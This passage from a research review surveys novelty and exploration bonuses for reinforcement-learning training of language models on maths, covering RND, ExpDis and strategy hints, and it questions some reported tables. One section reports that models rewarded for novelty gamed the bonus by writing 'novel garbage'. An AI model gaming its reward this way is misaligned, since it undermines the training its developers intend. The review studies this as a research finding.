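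With the best schedule, pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, or about two more problems out of 30. The researchers compared the schedules on the same tests they used to report the gain, so the 50.6% figure is probably slightly too high. The bonus also preserved the link between confidence and correctness, which weakened under plain GRPO.

Dai and colleagues' second bonus uses PPO's *critic*, a network that estimates the reward an unfinished answer will earn. They gave the critic several output heads, trained each on a different random part of the data, and rewarded the model for reaching text on which the heads' estimates differed. This should resist noise better than a bonus for surprise does. After training on many examples of gibberish that failed, the heads should all predict failure, so gibberish should stop earning a bonus even if its words remain unpredictable.

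The heads agreed more as training went on, and more on training problems than on unfamiliar ones. Average accuracy rose from 46.5% with ordinary PPO to 48.5% with four heads and 48.6% with 16, while two heads made almost no difference. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy, entropy and confidence, none of which can show whether the model found new methods.

### Counting answers that never repeat

The classic novelty bonus in reinforcement learning is $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times an agent has been in the same situation. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. A language model almost never writes the same long solution twice, so counting only exact matches would give almost every long solution the full bonus. Researchers therefore need a way to count similar solutions together.

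Dai and colleagues tried sorting solutions into cells by their embeddings and counting the solutions in each cell. Most solutions landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts did little to distinguish them. The measure missed differences between solutions, whereas the usual problem is that reworded solutions are counted as different.

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses coin flips to estimate how many times an answer has appeared. Each time an answer appears, the program gives it a random label of +1 or −1, and a small network learns to predict the labels. For an answer seen $N$ times, the best prediction is the average of its labels, and the expected square of that average is $1/N$. The network treats similar answers alike, so they effectively share a count. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses the same idea to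 choose which lines of reasoning to search further when a model is answering a question.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) takes a vector $\phi$ from the model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads or writes. In the version that later work adapted, the bonus is

$$\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Sigma=I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$$

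where the sum runs over earlier answers. If 99 earlier answers all have the same vector of length one, another copy earns $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, while an answer at right angles to them earns 1. So the formula counts how often the model has gone in each direction, and it works only as well as those directions separate ideas from wording.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts final answers instead. Final answers are easy to count, but the count, like semantic entropy, ignores differences in method, and a bonus for new answers can reward mistakes.

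*Random network distillation* (RND), the method behind OpenAI's prediction-based reward, avoids counting. It uses two small networks. One, $f^{*}$, has random weights that never change. The other, $f_\theta$, learns to copy the first one's output for every input it sees. The bonus is the copying error:

$$r_{\text{novelty}}=\lVert f^{*}(h)-f_\theta(h)\rVert$$

where $h$ describes the answer. The copy becomes accurate for familiar kinds of answer and stays inaccurate for unfamiliar ones. Since the first network always gives the same output for the same input, the copy can learn any answer that keeps coming back. But a language model can write endless different strings of gibberish, and the copy may never catch up with them.

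### A separate model for exploring

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, saw this happen when they rewarded novelty in all answers. Training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by writing what they call "novel garbage". They then gave the bonus only to correct answers:

$$r=r_{\text{correct}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{novelty}}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]+r_{\text{length}}$$

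where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 or −1, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus, and $r_{\text{length}}$ is a penalty for very long answers. For the novelty term, they averaged RND errors from three layers of the model's hidden states.

With this gated bonus added to DAPO, the baseline, answers became more varied but maths accuracy fell slightly. A gate can't guarantee that accuracy won't fall. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains nine unfamiliar right answers with a reward of 1.4, six familiar right answers with a reward of 1.0, and one wrong answer with a reward of −1. The average is 1.1, so the familiar right answers have a negative advantage, and training makes a reliable solution less common.

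The model also scored lower than its untrained version on tests outside mathematics, which covered general knowledge, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The researchers report these losses in charts and call them modest. They explain that a maths reward measures only a narrow part of what a model knows, so the reward doesn't fall when the rest deteriorates. A KL penalty might have limited the damage, but their runs didn't use one.

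Their solution, ExpDis (Exploration-Distillation), keeps the bonus away from the final model:

1. Train a copy of the model, the *explorer*, with the novelty bonus.
2. Discard its wrong answers, overlong answers and answers with repetition loops. Keep the shortest remaining answer to each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model, the *student*, to imitate those answers.
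4. Train the student with DAPO and no novelty bonus.

In the single-round version, the explorer gets 200 updates and the student 100, for a total of 300, the same as the DAPO baseline. The full version divides the same budget among several explorers and rounds, and each round starts from the previous round's student. The table gives averages over five maths tests.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B pass@1 | Pass@64 | Qwen3-4B pass@1 | Pass@64 | Ministral-3-3B pass@1 | Pass@64 |
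|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.8 | 61.1 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 81.1 | 29.6 | 60.1 |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3 | 76.2 | 63.6 | 82.8 | 30.9 | 62.4 |
| DAPO + novelty | 45.1 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 80.8 | 29.2 | 59.2 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 | 77.8 | 64.7 | 84.5 | 32.2 | 64.6 |
| ExpDis, full version | 51.8 | 83.0 | 66.5 | 87.6 | 34.8 | 72.6 |

The full version beats DAPO by 3.9 to 6.2 points on pass@1 and by 6.5 to 12.4 points on pass@64. Punjwani and Goldblum also report that ExpDis avoided the losses outside mathematics.

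Two rows of the table do not look like independent measurements. Each score for the longer DAPO run is midway between the scores for ordinary DAPO and single-round ExpDis, and each score for DAPO with novelty is three-quarters of the way from the untrained model's score to ordinary DAPO's. In the full results, both patterns hold to within 0.01 points for all three models and all seven values of $k$.

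Separate training runs would not show this pattern by chance, so these rows most likely come from a formula. The diversity results have a similar problem, since all five counts of distinct answers for Qwen3-4B are exactly 0.45 times the corresponding counts for Qwen3-1.7B.

Until the researchers explain these patterns, the table isn't evidence that a direct bonus lowers accuracy or that ExpDis beats a longer DAPO run. The other rows don't have these patterns, but they also need an independent rerun, which should be possible with the released code and checkpoints.

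### Novelty, filtering or a different recipe?

Even if the ExpDis scores are reliable, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the novelty bonus, because the published tables don't include an explorer trained without it. That baseline would show how much a model gains just from imitating its own filtered answers and then training again.

The closest substitute compares bonuses on Qwen3-1.7B, using one round of ExpDis for each. The nearest-neighbour bonus measures a correct answer's distance from the 16 most similar earlier ones, and the elliptical bonus is based on $\Sigma$.

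| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | MATH500 | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 50.1 | 36.9 | 37.7 | 74.2 | 29.3 | 45.6 |
| ExpDis, nearest neighbours | 50.8 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 75.0 | 29.8 | 47.4 |
| ExpDis, elliptical | 51.6 | 38.2 | 44.8 | 75.3 | 30.4 | 48.1 |
| ExpDis, RND | 52.8 | 39.2 | 46.3 | 75.8 | 30.7 | 48.9 |

All three bonuses beat DAPO, which could mean that any sensible measure of novelty works or that most of the improvement comes from the rest of the recipe. Over half of the gain with RND comes from AIME 2026, which has 30 problems.

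Filtering seems necessary. On AIME 2024, imitating unfiltered answers before the final training gave 49.8%, slightly below DAPO. Imitating filtered answers gave 49.8% without the final training and 52.8% with it. However, when the researchers pooled answers from three explorers and kept every correct one, the average over five tests was 49.0%, against 49.5% with the full filter. So most of the filter's benefit may come from removing wrong answers, and less from choosing short ones.

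Extra data is a less likely explanation, since the student imitates at most 500 answers per round, all written by copies of the same model. But the student's final training used a learning rate one-fifth of the DAPO baseline's. The lower rate could itself preserve variety, and running DAPO at that rate would test this.

Another doubt about RND is that, in the full version, the copying network's error may be closer to an arbitrary score than to a measure of novelty. The network has little time to learn what is familiar, because it starts afresh each round and takes one training step per update. With three explorers and four rounds, each explorer gets only 16 or 17 updates per round.

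Student accuracy peaked at a bonus strength of around $\lambda=0.5$, which is some evidence that the bonus matters. At $\lambda=2$, the explorer gave an average of 23.6 different final answers per AIME problem, but its student gave only 7.9, fewer than the untrained model's 8.9. At most one final answer per problem can be right, so the explorer's additional answers were wrong, and the filter removed them.

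The rise in pass@k could come from greater reliability, so it doesn't establish Punjwani and Goldblum's conclusion that ExpDis gives more varied correct solutions. Pass@64 also doesn't settle whether ExpDis added solutions, because Zhang and colleagues' trained model led at 64 tries but had lost its lead by 256.

A better test used Darling's maths classifier to group solutions by approach. For Qwen3-1.7B, the number of groups per answer fell from 0.100 to 0.096 under DAPO and rose to 0.143 under the full ExpDis. This suggests some new variety of method, although the count includes wrong solutions, and the classifier can treat a different intermediate step as a different approach. The researchers don't report reading the solutions to check. The explorers' scores generally fell on the researchers' own measure of whether an answer's reasoning supports its result, and the filter checks only the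 result, length and repetition.

### Suggesting a strategy instead

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, get variety by suggesting methods instead of rewarding novelty. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, writes two short hints for each training problem, such as "generating functions" or "Pythagorean theorem". On average, half of the rollouts get one of these hints. An extra training term trains the main model to produce the successful solutions without the hint.

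Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 48.9% on five maths tests after this training, compared with 45.4% for GRPO with the same eight rollouts per problem. GRPO needed 32 rollouts to reach 48.7% and used nearly three times as much computing power. About 60% of the gain at eight rollouts came from AMC 2023, a test with 40 problems. This training also scored higher than GRPO on a second model and in programming.

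On four of the tests, training with randomly chosen hints gave 59.8%, while training with the hints that most improved the model's success gave 55.2%, slightly below GRPO's 55.7%. Lee and colleagues conclude that hints help mainly by varying the reasoning.

But the results seem sensitive to small changes. The method has a setting that gives more credit to successes under reliable hints when it is above 1, and under unreliable hints when it is below 1. Accuracy was 55.6% at 0.9, 56.7% at 1.0 and 59.8% at 1.1. Raising the setting from 1.0 to 1.1 seems unlikely to improve accuracy by three points, so much of the method's lead could be variation between runs.

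The researchers had GPT-4o mini count the distinct strategies in eight solutions to each of 200 problems, with instructions to ignore phrasing. It found extra strategies more often when the model solving the problems had hints. This shows that hints change what a model tries, but not that the model keeps the variety after training.

They also took one geometry problem that only their trained model had solved and sorted 32 attempts at it by strategy. Their model found the right answer six times with the shoelace formula, which gives a polygon's area from the coordinates of its corners. The GRPO model failed all 32 times, often by running out of space during long derivations. It had tried the shoelace formula once, so the hints made common a method that ordinary training already produced, though rarely.
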